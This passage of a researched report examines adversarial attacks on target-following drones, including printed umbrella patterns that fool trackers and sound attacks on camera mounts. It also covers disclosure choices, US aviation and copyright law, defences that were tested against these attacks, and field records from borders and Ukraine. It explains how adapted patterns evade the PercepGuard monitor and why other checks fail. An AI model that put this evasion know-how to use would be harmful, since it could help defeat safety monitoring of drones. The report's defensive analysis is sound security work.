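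| The manufacturer | Faces questions from customers | Gets time to work, with less pressure to finish |

Naming the drones in the umbrella study gave attackers little useful information. The attacker is the person being followed and can't choose the drone, and the same umbrella worked on all three models. The names helped owners, who could stop relying on the drone to keep its distance. Naming them was less fair to DJI and HoverAir, because it could make them look less safe than rivals that weren't tested. In *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, Xie explains that the team chose these models for their technology and market share, so the results don't show that an untested brand is safer.

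Withholding the camera mount's name gives more protection against the sound attack, because an attacker has to obtain and study an identical mount, which is harder without the name. Someone who knows the market might still recognise the mount from the photographs of test setups and the measurements that Li and colleagues published.

If researchers withhold their findings, the drone's owners miss the chance to take precautions that would help even without a fix. The flight trials depended on a device attached to the aircraft, so an operator can remove most of the danger by inspecting the camera mount before take-off and controlling who services it. That advice applies to any drone with a gimbal, and researchers can give it without naming a model.

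The larger problem is that Li and colleagues set no date for releasing the name. Many researchers give companies a deadline, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. This works well when the maker can send out an update. Most countermeasures to the sound attack require new hardware, so drones already sold may never be protected. A deadline would have let the maker prepare and told customers when to expect the name.

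Neither disclosure has led to a publicly known fix. A DJI spokesperson confirmed to Military.com that the company had received the umbrella findings, but declined to discuss the uses the article described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". That does not answer the safety question, because the drones in the study were following a person across a field, which is what DJI sells them for. DJI neither disputed the results nor promised an update. HoverAir and the unnamed maker do not appear to have commented publicly.

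### What the teams released

Xie and colleagues released almost all of their digital materials: the code, the trackers they attacked, the video dataset and the finished patterns. Their project page also links to a ready-made software environment, so others don't have to install each part. The release doesn't cover the flight tests, because repeating them requires a drone and a printed umbrella, but it includes recorded videos and the scripts that measure them.

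The best argument for releasing the code is that other people can check the work. The team estimates that repeating the test of the progressive design takes about four hours of computing, and the comparison with photo umbrellas about forty. A sceptic could also read the code to see whether the mix-up between lengths and areas in the published formula affected the patterns. Developers of defences benefit too, because if each had to compute their own attack, a defence might look good only because its developer had produced a weak pattern.

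The argument against publishing finished patterns is that people can use them without the expertise and powerful graphics card needed to compute them. Researchers cannot withdraw a file once people have copied it, and a manufacturer may need months to retrain a tracker.

How much harm publication could do depends on the pattern. Most of the patterns failed on every commercial drone, so publishing them helps reviewers and is of almost no use to a smuggler. One pattern worked on all three products. The team could have released the others and shared that one on request with manufacturers and defence researchers until the makers had responded. However, a person with a stalker's drone overhead might want the pattern more than anyone, and a request procedure would keep them from getting it.

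Li and colleagues published their simulation, some data and the tools for measuring how a mount responds to sound, but withheld software and hardware details that would enable a direct attack. Their project page carries two badges from IEEE, the engineering society behind the conference, one for making the materials available and one for materials that work. The badges apply to the released files, so they do not mean anyone has repeated the flights.

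This restriction protects less than it seems to. The measuring tools perform the first stage of the attack, and the paper still lists the equipment the team used. Assembling and programming that equipment would be a real obstacle for an outsider, but a determined group would have a good description to start from. Other scientists can check the simulation but not the more important result, the six switches in ten flights, because they don't know which drone the team used and don't have the missing software.

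### Aviation, radio and copyright law

Researchers must follow the law even when their intentions are good. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's main rules for small drones, known as Part 107, require a certified pilot who keeps the aircraft in sight and normally below 400 feet. They also restrict flights over people who are not taking part and forbid careless or reckless flying. The rule against careless flying matters in these trials because the team is trying to make the drone do something its pilot did not command. The best evidence of care is a cleared field and a pilot who can take over at once. The agency's rules do not apply indoors.

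Radio law rules out some outdoor tests. US law forbids transmitting without authorisation and deliberately interfering with authorised signals, so the satellite experiments needed official approval or a shielded room. These rules do not affect tests that use a printed umbrella, because the umbrella transmits nothing.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids researchers from breaking a digital lock on a drone's copyrighted software, even if they own the drone. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current one for security research lasts until October 2027. It applies to researchers who lawfully acquired the device or have its owner's permission, work in good faith in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security.

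The exemption covers breaking the lock but not distributing tools for breaking it. It could therefore be lawful to extract a tracker from a drone to study it, but unlawful to publish the extraction tool. Black-box trials, such as flying a commercial drone at an umbrella, don't involve opening the drone's software, which makes them legally simpler as well as more realistic.

The exemption does not override other laws either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing.

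### Kevin Finisterre and DJI's bug bounty

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. DJI announced one in August 2017, with rewards of up to $30,000, before publishing detailed terms. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre found that DJI's developers had left secret keys in code they had posted publicly. The keys gave access to company storage holding customers' flight logs and identity documents.

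Finisterre gave his account in an essay that November, *Why I walked away from $30,000 of DJI bounty money*. He wrote that DJI had confirmed by e-mail that its servers were within the programme and had offered him the top reward. It then sent a contract that, in his view, restricted what he could say publicly without protecting him from legal action. DJI also raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in a letter. He refused to sign, gave up the money and published.

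DJI called the researcher's access to its server unauthorised. It said he had threatened the company and refused standard terms meant to protect confidential data and allow time for repairs.

The two accounts disagree about who behaved badly, but they agree that no published document settled beforehand which systems researchers could enter, what to do if they found customer data, when they could publish, and whether DJI promised not to sue. Companies can reasonably ask for silence while they fix a flaw. If the silence has no end date, a researcher who accepts the payment gives up the freedom to warn the public.

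Finisterre's position was riskier than that of Xie and colleagues, the umbrella team, because he had entered a company's servers and seen strangers' documents, while they had attacked drones they had bought, in front of their own camera. Researchers can also report a flaw without joining a bounty programme, giving up the reward but keeping control over publication.

### Why the umbrella team's drone work ended before 22 December 2025

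Xie and colleagues state that they completed all drone data and experiments before 22 December 2025, the date the central restriction of the American Security Drone Act took effect. They give no reason for the statement, but it directly follows their thanks to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NASA for funding. Congress had passed the law two years earlier over security concerns about foreign-made drones. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Notice* (2025), it bars the use of federal money to buy or operate drones from listed foreign companies, whether the money comes through a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement.

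In the statement, the team is therefore almost certainly declaring that it complied with its funders' rules. The Federal Communications Commission's decision of the same day blocks only new models, so it would not have stopped the flights.

The Act now restricts research on the most common products. University of Illinois' *Federal Drone Restrictions for University Projects* names four prohibited makers, including DJI and Autel but not HoverAir. MIT's *Federal Prohibition on Certain Drones in Federally Funded Research* warns that the list can grow. The University of Colorado tells its researchers that the ban applies even to drones they bought earlier.

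Universities describe the ban's reach differently. Columbia University's *Prohibition on Unmanned Aircraft Systems* refers to federal contracts and subcontracts, while MIT includes grants. The difference probably comes from the procurement regulation that enforces the Act. Lee (2025) describes this regulation as applying to contracts in *New federal policy in effect regulating drone procurement*. The Act also covers grants, which is how NSF usually funds universities.

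According to UC Merced's *Drone Use in Federally Funded Projects*, the restrictions on DJI drones run until December 2028 and do not affect projects that use only non-federal money. The Act also lets a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security but not NSF or NASA, make exceptions for cybersecurity research in the national interest. Researchers who build their own drone may not avoid the restrictions, because Maynard Nexsen's *American Security Drone Act* (2026) says that the ban extends to certain components and software.

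The rule makes it harder to find out whether the disclosures worked. Repeating the ten flights with updated software would test any change DJI made to its tracker after hearing about the umbrella, but Xie and colleagues can no longer use their federal grants for that. The same may be true of Li and colleagues, whom NSF also funded, but outsiders cannot tell because the drone's maker has not been named.

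## Tests of defences

No manufacturer has announced a fix for the umbrella attack or the sound attack, so the evidence on defences comes from researchers. Most of the defences they have tested were first developed to protect driverless cars. Because an attacker may deceive the tracker, these defences compare its output with a second source of information and raise an alarm when the two disagree.

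Comparing two sources helps only if the attacker cannot control both. If a second neural network processes the same image, the attacker has to fool both networks, but both still receive a picture of the umbrella the attacker designed. A laser rangefinder or an altimeter does not depend on what is printed on the umbrella.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes some simple checks. One flags an object that keeps appearing and disappearing between frames, and another learns how large boxes usually are in each part of the picture. Most were designed for object detection, where software labels everything in view. A distance-pulling attack is harder for these checks to catch, because the label "person" stays correct and only the box size is wrong. Xie and colleagues tested three published defences, which use different second sources of information,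 against their own attack.

### Whether the box behaves like a person's

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard. It takes the position, height and width of the box that a detector draws around an object over several frames, and feeds them into a neural network that classifies the object from these numbers alone. A person's box is usually taller than it is wide and moves more slowly than a car's. If the network classifies the object as a car but the detector has labelled it a person, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

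On driving video, PercepGuard raised false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time and caught up to 99 per cent of attacks by people unaware of it. When attackers also tried to evade it, the detection rate fell to 85.6 per cent. Man and colleagues then added the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object, which brought the rate back to 99 per cent in simulation. The extra data helped because an object labelled as a person is unlikely to keep pace with a fast car, whatever the shape of its bounding box.

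*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by another team, reports a weaker result for PercepGuard, an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attack sequences. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were real, and 1 is perfect. The original rates of 99 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms would have given about 0.97 if half of the test sequences had been clean. But the team was comparing PercepGuard with a defence of its own and found the test sequences hard to construct, so the test may explain part of the gap.

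Xie and colleagues ran the released PercepGuard model on the tracker's last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever it classified the track as anything but a pedestrian. It raised alarms on 0.7 per cent of normal footage and 60.7 per cent of footage with the umbrella attack. They then computed new patterns designed to also evade PercepGuard, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8 per cent.

Avoiding the check did not weaken the attack on average. On recorded video, the mean score across the four trackers was 53.6 per cent with the original patterns and 57.3 per cent with the new ones. The check would be much more useful if evading it made the attack weaker.

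Xie and colleagues describe testing only the version that reads boxes, not the one with independent motion data, which had resisted adapted attacks best. A drone measures its own speed, so it could work out how fast the person must have moved to explain a change in the box. If the box around someone 12 metres away halves in height within half a second, that person would have had to move another 12 metres away in that time, at 24 metres a second, or about twice a sprinter's top speed. A pattern that shrank the box gradually could still pass, but the drone would approach more slowly and the pilot would have longer to notice.

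PercepGuard also assumes a camera fixed to a car and pointing in one direction. A following drone keeps turning to centre its subject, so the position of the subject's bounding box gives less information than it would from a car-mounted camera.

### Whether there is a body inside the box

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks that a tracked person has a head, torso and limbs in the right place. A pose estimator, a network that locates body parts, finds each set of parts in the picture. Software pairs each set with one of the tracker's boxes, divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and raises an alarm if the result is below one half. Another network checks that the parts move plausibly over time.

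The check is well suited to detecting distance pulling. If the box shrinks to half the person's height and half the width, it covers only a quarter of the body's outline, and the alarm goes off. But a box that covers just over half the outline would pass. Such a box could still bring a drone from 12 metres away to about 8.5, if the controller keeps the box's area constant and the umbrella is as big as the person.

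In Muller and colleagues' own tests, their check caught 99.49 per cent of digital attacks on pedestrians. They report false alarm rates of 1.78 per cent for driving and 2.98 per cent for surveillance, but an overall rate of 3.29 per cent, which cannot be an average of those two. They also give conflicting figures for how much stronger an attack must be to evade the check, with 30 times stronger in the abstract and 49.9 per cent stronger in the text.

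VOGUES's developers had not released the network that checks movement, so Xie and colleagues tested a version they had partly rebuilt. They also adapted it from multi-object to single-object tracking. The table gives the percentage of footage that set off each alarm, averaged over the same four trackers.

| Defence | Normal footage | Ordinary umbrella | Umbrella attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
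|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7 | Not reported | 60.7 | 2.8 |
| VOGUES | 3.7 | 66.3 | 88.8 | 52.4 |

VOGUES responded to umbrellas far more than to attacks. Any umbrella hides the upper body, so the pose estimator finds too few body parts to match the bounding box. On three of the four trackers, the adapted patterns set off fewer alarms than a plain umbrella.

An alarm is therefore a poor indicator of whether an umbrella is dangerous. If half the umbrellas opened in front of a drone carried an attack pattern, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack only from 50 to 57 per cent at the rates in the table. With adapted patterns, an alarm would lower it to 44 per cent.

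If a drone stopped following at each alarm, a shop-bought umbrella would stop it most of the time, making it unusable in the rain. Without the defence, the three commercial drones kept following normally when the person was behind a plain black umbrella. The defence would also give anyone who wanted to escape a much easier attack. A pilot who kept having to restart the tracking would soon switch the defence off.

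The defence would do less harm if an alarm only stopped the drone from coming closer. The drone could keep its camera on the umbrella and hold its position until it detected a whole person again. After a false alarm, it would miss some footage if the person walked away, but it would not stop tracking them immediately. Xie and colleagues tested the alarms but not the drone's response to them.

### Why most alarms would be false

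Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose a police force makes 10,000 following flights a year, and someone uses an attack umbrella on 10 of them. Suppose also that the defence classifies each flight once, at PercepGuard's rates for attackers who have not adapted to it.

The defence would catch about 6 of the 10 attacks. On the other 9,990 flights, a false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce about 70 false alarms, so only 6 of the 76 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06 per cent. If attackers used adapted patterns, the force would get the same 70 false alarms and probably no real ones.

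The drone would need many verdicts per flight. The published rates must be based on short stretches of video, since a handful of whole test videos could not produce a figure as small as 0.7 per cent. If the defence gave a verdict every second, a ten-minute flight would produce 600 verdicts and, at a false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, about four false alarms.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would work less well if false alarms came in clusters. There is some sign that they do, since all of PercepGuard's false alarms in these tests came with one tracker, MixFormer, at a rate of 2.6 per cent.

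### Whether the drone itself moves strangely

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) noticed that printed patches rarely fool a car's camera steadily. As the car approaches, the false object flickers in and out, and the car brakes and accelerates in jerks. Their defence, *VisionGuard*, detects these attacks without analysing the camera image. It predicts the car's next movements from its recent ones, compares the predictions with satellite and motion-sensor readings, and raises an alarm when the differences accumulate.

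The method assumes that the attack object stands still and that nobody has tampered with the satellite or motion sensors. Han and colleagues report high detection rates against nine attacks in tests on driverless cars.

Unlike the detectors in those cars, a tracker searches near its last box, so its errors tend to persist from frame to frame. A drone following a false box moves forward smoothly, as it would behind someone walking away. Xie and colleagues tested VisionGuard in a simulator, with the drone and the person moving along a single line. They trained it on one normal flight and tested it on one attacked flight and another normal one, each about 13 seconds long. The attacked flight set off no alarm at any threshold they tried, including thresholds at which the normal flight did.

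One simulated flight is very little evidence, but the result makes sense. The drone did exactly what its controller commanded, so its motion showed no sign of the attack. Han and colleagues describe earlier defences that compare a drone's sensed motion with the motion expected from its commands. These can expose a false sensor reading, but they would miss a false target because the drone would still move as commanded.

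A motion check might do better when the drone's approach is badly controlled. The DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 sometimes flew into the umbrella at speed, and it is unusual for a drone to rush suddenly at a person who has been walking. VisionGuard has not been flown on either drone.

### Measuring the distance separately

A pattern printed on an umbrella changes the size of the tracking box but not the person's distance from the drone. A separate distance sensor would therefore be a much better check than a second analysis of the same image. None of the tests above included such a sensor.

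Stereo cameras are the cheapest option, since some drones already carry them to avoid obstacles. Their distance estimates are most accurate at close range, when a collision is near. With a focal length of 500 pixels and 10 centimetres between the lenses, a matching error of one pixel can make a distance of 12 metres measure as anything from 9.7 to 15.8 metres. At 3 metres, the same error gives 2.8 to 3.2 metres.

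A lidar or radar sensor would measure roughly the distance to the umbrella, which is an arm's length in front of the person. Radar works much like lidar but uses radio waves. It usually locates objects less precisely, so in a crowd it might measure the distance to someone else. Both sensors add weight and cost, which matters most on the smallest drones.

The drone would also need a rule for when the tracker and the range sensor disagree about distance. If it used the shorter distance, an attacker would have to make the person seem far away to both. The two-projector attack on stereo cameras could make a distant obstacle appear close, but under this rule that would only stop the drone. The rule would not prevent a target switch, because the drone would correctly measure the distance to the wrong person.

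A drone without a range sensor can still make a rough second estimate of distance from its height and camera angle. Suppose it is 5 metres up and 12 metres from a person on flat ground. The umbrella halves the height of the box, so the box-size rule gives 24 metres. At that distance, the person's feet would be about 12 degrees below the horizontal. If the bottom of the false box is on the umbrella, a metre above the ground, it appears about 20 degrees below the horizontal. The drone could detect that difference even if its camera angle were off by a degree or two.

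The method fails on slopes and steps, and a drone usually measures its height from the take-off point, not from the ground below it. The method would therefore be more useful for telling a drone to stop approaching than for precise measurement. Nobody in these studies has tested it against an umbrella.

#### Minimum distances and speed limits

A minimum distance protects the subject only if it relies on a measurement that the attacker cannot falsify and allows for braking. A drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and must stop within half a metre can fly no faster than 2.2 metres per second (√(2 × 5 × 0.5)). The Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 metres per second when Xie and colleagues recorded its screen. The speed limit would therefore have to decrease as the drone approached the subject.

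The right minimum distance between a drone and its target depends on the threat. Keeping 9 metres away would put a drone at the edge of a net gun's reach, but it would stop a Neo or HoverAir from filming at its usual distance of about 2 metres. A limit of 1.5 metres would suit those drones and prevent most collisions, though a person could still hit the drone with an umbrella.

#### What the Mini 4 Pro may already do

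Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its tracking before it acts and that the two smaller drones do not. They base this on DJI's documentation for app developers and on the smaller drones' crashes, but they could not read the drones' software to confirm it. The smaller drones also started much closer, which may help explain the crashes.

### Making the tracker harder to fool

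Adversarial training adds attacked images to a network's training examples so that it learns to give the right answer despite the attack. Certified defences come with a proof that no patch below a certain size can change the output.

One certified method classifies many partial views of an image and takes a vote. Suppose 75 of 100 views produce the answer "person", and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most 20 views. The attacker can change at most 20 votes, so "person" still wins by at least 55 to 45. This guarantee depends on the patch being small. An umbrella that hides a person's upper body would appear in most views that contain the person, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

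Han and colleagues say that certified methods take too much computing for real-time use on large images. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defences or adversarial training for single-object trackers, since most such work protects software that labels images.

Blurring or resizing the picture before the tracker reads it is simpler, but Xie and colleagues consider it ineffective against patterns designed to work despite changes in light and angle. In 2020 the team that later published *IoU Attack* proposed a defence for trackers that repeatedly adjusts each frame to cancel hostile noise. Xie and colleagues judge it too slow for a drone, and it targets small changes to pixels, not printed objects. Muller and colleagues also object that noise cancelling can pull the box off the target when there is no attack.

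Training also cannot remove the ambiguity in a single picture, where a small image of a person on an umbrella can look much like a real person farther away. A tracker trained to reject small figures would lose real people in the distance.

### Filtering satellite and gyroscope signals

Flight software often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the drone's position from its motion sensors and corrects the prediction with each satellite reading. The filter can reject a reading that is too far from the prediction. This stops a false position that suddenly jumps 50 metres, but a slow drift can get through. If the false position moves half a metre per second and the receiver reports ten times a second, each reading shifts by only 5 centimetres.

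Adding up the small differences over time would help, but motion sensors also drift. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high puts the predicted position off by 18 metres after a minute. The software cannot distinguish that error from an attack of the same size unless it has another reference, such as a camera that tracks the ground.

For gyroscopes, the filter has to act before the signal is sampled. A simple electronic filter that starts to weaken signals above 100 cycles a second would cut a vibration at 1,010 cycles a second to about a tenth of its strength and leave slow rotations almost unchanged. An attacker could respond with a louder sound.

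### Stopping an overload

Some attacks aim to make a tracker too slow to use. Multi-object trackers are vulnerable because they compare every track with every new detection. Each false detection can start a track that the software keeps for a while after the object disappears, so the number of comparisons grows. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scene with two pedestrians, which needs about 4 comparisons per frame. If an attacker adds five false objects per frame and the tracker keeps each for four frames, it has 20 tracks and makes about 100 comparisons per frame.

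TrackShield, published in October 2026, limits how many tracks and detections the software may compare in each frame. When the numbers look abnormal for the scene, it also restricts new tracks and deletes recent or weak ones. Gu and colleagues tested it on street video from the MOT17 benchmark, using an embedded computer rather than a drone. The table shows results for one of the videos.

| Measure | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, TrackShield |
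|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking time per frame | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Tracks kept in memory, average | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
| Frames that took over 50 ms in total | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| True boxes missed, out of 12,075 | 3,860 | 8,263 | 12,047 |

The accuracy figures come from a separate replay of the same video with slightly different settings. They show that TrackShield kept the tracker fast but left it almost unable to find its target, which would be enough for someone trying to escape a surveillance drone. TrackShield still helps because the rest of the software keeps running, so a drone could detect the problem, hover and alert its pilot instead of flying on old information.

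TrackShield also raises false alarms. At its normal setting, it lowered a standard accuracy score on clean video from 57.57 to 56.51. At its most sensitive setting, it intervened on nearly every clean frame and the score fell to 17.43. On another video, where the attack barely worked, TrackShield still cut the number of tracks to about a tenth of normal.

The attack altered the video digitally, with no limit on how visible the changes were, and its designers had full knowledge of the undefended system. Gu and colleagues did not test attacks redesigned to get around TrackShield. Its limit on comparisons would hold against such attacks too, but it does not cover other stages of the tracker. In a tracker that also compares people's appearance, processing a frame under attack took 26.65 seconds without TrackShield and 10.94 seconds with it.

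### What has been tested in flight

None of these teams flew a target-following drone with any of these defences running. PercepGuard and VOGUES were tested against the umbrella patterns only on recorded video, VisionGuard was tested against them in a simulator, and TrackShield ran on a computer on the ground. Li and colleagues used a simulation to test a speed limit for the camera mount.

Flight tests give mixed, indirect evidence about independent sensors as a defence. A magnetometer kept one of the drones tested by Son and colleagues flying when it was exposed to sound, but projectors deceived a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 even though it has several sensors.

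A useful flight test would fly the same drone against an attack umbrella, a plain umbrella and no umbrella, with the defence on and off. Each combination would need more than ten flights, because even if a defence stopped the attack in 30 flights out of 30, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

### Whether a software update could fix it

Some press coverage of the umbrella attack claims that no software update can fix the flaw, which is probably true if a fix means that the tracker never mistakes a pattern for its target. Xie and colleagues evaded PercepGuard almost completely, VOGUES could not tell an attack from an ordinary umbrella, and a retrained tracker would give attackers a new network to study.

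The claim is much weaker if fixing the flaw means that the drone no longer flies at the person. An update could limit approach speed, compare the box with the camera angle, or make the drone hold its distance and ask the pilot to confirm the target when the box shrinks without explanation. If the drone has forward stereo cameras or lidar, the update could also use them to measure the distance to the subject. None of these changes would make the tracker harder to fool, so a person could still use an umbrella to make the drone stop following.

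An update cannot add a forward range sensor to a drone that lacks one, and a drone following from 2 metres has little room to correct a mistake. The claim is therefore more plausible for the Neo and the HoverAir X1 than for the Mini 4 Pro, but no one has published a flight test of an update on any of the three.

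## Records from the field: borders, policing and war

When researchers test an attack, they choose the drone, the place and the moment. Border agencies, police forces and armies fly drones for thousands of hours among people who want to evade them, so their records could show which weaknesses opponents exploit in practice. The records are patchy, because agencies count flights, arrests and accidents but rarely note what the tracking software did.

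### The Predators on the Mexican border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began flying the Predator B, an unarmed version of the military's MQ-9 Reaper, in the mid-2000s. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, published a harsh audit of the programme. According to Defense One's *DHS* (2015), the department had promised 23,296 flight hours and delivered 5,102, and each hour had cost $12,225 instead of the expected $2,468. Since a year has 8,760 hours, CBP had on average less than one drone in the air at any moment.

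KJZZ (2015), a public radio station in Arizona, reported that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drones patrolled 170 miles of the almost 2,000-mile border with Mexico. The inspector general found "little or no evidence" that the drones were worth their price of $18 million each, a judgement CBP rejected. The drones had helped in only 2 per cent of apprehensions on the south-west border.

That 2 per cent is poor value for money, but it is weak evidence of how well the drones track people. With less than one drone in the air on average, covering less than a tenth of the border, they could not have contributed to many arrests even if they never lost anyone. The same applies to an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that each arrest made with a drone's help cost $32,000, compared with less than $9,000 for the average arrest. Cato used official data for 2013 to 2016,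 partly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Automatic following was also still in development in December 2015, when Timothy Bennett, a science and technology programme manager at DHS, said the department was helping to pay for equipment that would let the MQ-9 and other aircraft detect a person moving on the ground and follow them. The department also wanted drones that could detect movement and decide whether to alert an operator, which would reduce the number of staff needed. The audit therefore mostly describes drones with manually steered cameras, and no comparable public figures show how well automatic following works.

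The Border Patrol no longer flies only large drones. A speaker quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US officials gravely concerned cartels will take fight at border* said the agency is buying drones in bulk to "flood the border", and that staff in its operations centres look at 12 screens at a time, covering ground sensors, air sensors, radio and phone calls. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, also uses large drones to watch the Mediterranean, and they fly far too high to be affected by an umbrella or a loudspeaker.

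In February 2026 the US military shot down a CBP border drone with a laser over south-west Texas (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *Our heads are exploding*). Aviation authorities then restricted the airspace around Fort Hancock for four months, according to The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026). The shootdown was a human error, because the military failed to recognise a friendly aircraft.

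### Did smugglers deceive border drones in 2015?

The best-known claim that criminals have attacked border drones through their sensors also comes from Bennett. He said on 16 December 2015 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that traffickers were putting money into "spoofing and jamming GPS systems". As a result, he said, officers trying to map drug routes could not get good coordinates.

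False positioning signals would make a drone's map wrong without disrupting its tracking. The drone calculates a person's location from its own position, its height and the direction of its camera. If false signals shift its position by 300 metres, the person's trail also shifts by 300 metres on the map, while the video and the bounding box look normal. An operator would notice only by comparing the map with landmarks in the video. So even if Bennett was right, the officers he described could see a smuggler but had the wrong location for him.

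Several things support the claim. Bennett was a named official who worked on this technology, and he described a specific effect on operations. This was also technically feasible, since Lin Huang and Qing Yang, researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, had used false satellite signals to get around a DJI Phantom's geofence, the software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas.

But DHS could not tell Defense One how often such attacks happened, and Bennett gave no date, place or drone model. He also spoke of spoofing and jamming together. Either could produce bad coordinates, and a jammer is much simpler to use.

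RNT Foundation's *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025) reports that DHS withdrew the claim in January 2016, saying that the statement was an error and that nobody had spoofed its drones. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS and has an interest in publicising spoofing, so its report of a correction that weakens its own case is fairly credible. It does not explain how the error arose. Bennett may have confused jamming with spoofing, or the department may have regretted saying so much. Either way, the claim is unconfirmed and does not count as a documented attack.

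Bennett's point about small drones still holds. He said that equipment for detecting interference might add 5 pounds to a 25-pound drone, reducing its payload or flying time. Michael Buscher, who headed a company that sold drones to police near the border, told Defense One that forces would call him with a federal grant of $25,000 when the cameras alone on his aircraft cost $120,000. Buscher had an interest in selling the more expensive product, but it seems likely that local forces bought what they could afford.

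### Jamming is the attack people report

Officials have since spoken more openly about jamming, which drowns out a signal instead of imitating it. In September 2025 Christopher Erickson, who manages satellite navigation and radio spectrum policy for the US Air Force's space acquisition office, told a conference in Baltimore that GPS jamming was becoming more frequent along the border. He called it purposeful and linked it to cartels moving things across. According to Location Business News' *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025), Dana Goward, the RNT Foundation's president, said one aim was to distract and delay Border Patrol drones. The Border Patrol did not answer the publication's questions by its deadline. Erickson is a better source than Goward for the jamming, but he did not mention any lost drone.

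Other jammers disrupt the radio link. NewsNation's *Mexican cartels using devices to disrupt U.S. drones* describes a border-wide alert in which Border Patrol officials warned that members of the Cartel del Noreste were using devices that detect drones and overpower the pilot's signal at ranges of up to about a mile. Brandon Judd, the president of the agents' union, called the alert a "knee-jerk reaction" to something the agency should already have been watching for.

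The officials also warned that jamming works better the farther the pilot is from the drone. Radio signals weaken with distance, so if the pilot is 2 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 16 times as strong as the pilot's.

According to the alert, a drone that loses its link will crash, but many drones hover or fly home instead. A drone that follows someone using its own camera and computer doesn't need the link to keep going, so autonomous tracking makes this kind of jamming less useful to a smuggler. But jamming also prevents the pilot from pausing the drone. Unless the drone's software stops following when the link drops, someone could jam the link and then open an attack umbrella, and the pilot couldn't intervene. No public report describes anyone doing both.

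### Why police errors leave few traces

Police records are hard to use as evidence on drones that follow people, though they ought to be the best source because police drones do this in cities every day. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules, a pilot must report an accident that seriously injures someone, knocks them unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to anything other than the drone. Police forces can also fly under separate permissions for public agencies. If a drone switches from a suspect to a stranger without causing injury or damage, the mistake need not appear in any accident record.

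Incident databases do not fill the gap, because they depend largely on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news reports about harm from AI, so it misses any tracking error that journalists don't hear about. Its summaries can also be wrong. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) places the impact at a gas station, but reporters who interviewed investigators wrote that the drone hit a wall on the way there. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

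So the scarcity of recorded tracking failures is weak evidence of how often police drones follow the wrong person. It does suggest that serious injuries from such failures are rare, since those would probably reach the news.

The missing figures would be easy to collect, because the drone's software already detects when tracking starts, when confidence drops and when the pilot has to select the target again. A force that published its losses per hour of automatic following, separated by day and night or by open and crowded places, would let outsiders see what is normal. The force could then investigate a location where losses were ten times as common as elsewhere. This would reveal a repeated attack better than any single log, because one lost target has too many innocent explanations.

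### Automatic final approach in Ukraine

War gives the clearest evidence of how drones perform against skilled opposition. In Ukraine both armies use what soldiers call "last mile" autonomy. A remote pilot selects the target and software then flies the final stage of the attack (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). The armies use this method mainly because such drones resist electronic jamming, according to *NYT* (2026), the Belarusian news site Charter 97's summary of New York Times reporting.

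Armies have put trackers into their drones because the radio link was the first thing to fail. This fits what officials report from the Mexican border. On the battlefield and at the border, opponents with money and technical skill are known to have attacked radio and satellite signals.

In an automatic final approach, the software has to hold its target for seconds, while following can require it to do so for minutes. A tracker with a 1 per cent chance of losing its target in any given second would get through a 10-second approach about 90 per cent of the time, but would get through a 10-minute pursuit only about once in 400 attempts. A tracker that is good enough for an attack could therefore be useless for surveillance.

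Making the bounding box shrink draws a following drone closer, but this doesn't help people defending themselves against an attack drone, which is already trying to reach its target. They need the drone to lose its target or switch to a worthless one.

#### Hit rates

Nobody outside the armies can verify the reported hit rates for these weapons. The figures come from manufacturers and military units, which have reasons to make them look good, and they depend heavily on which launches are included. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming and weather stop 40, and 45 of the other 60 strike their targets. The unit can accurately report a hit rate of either 45 per cent or 75 per cent. Only the second figure is much use for judging the tracker, and even that one mixes errors by the software with errors by the pilot who chose the target.

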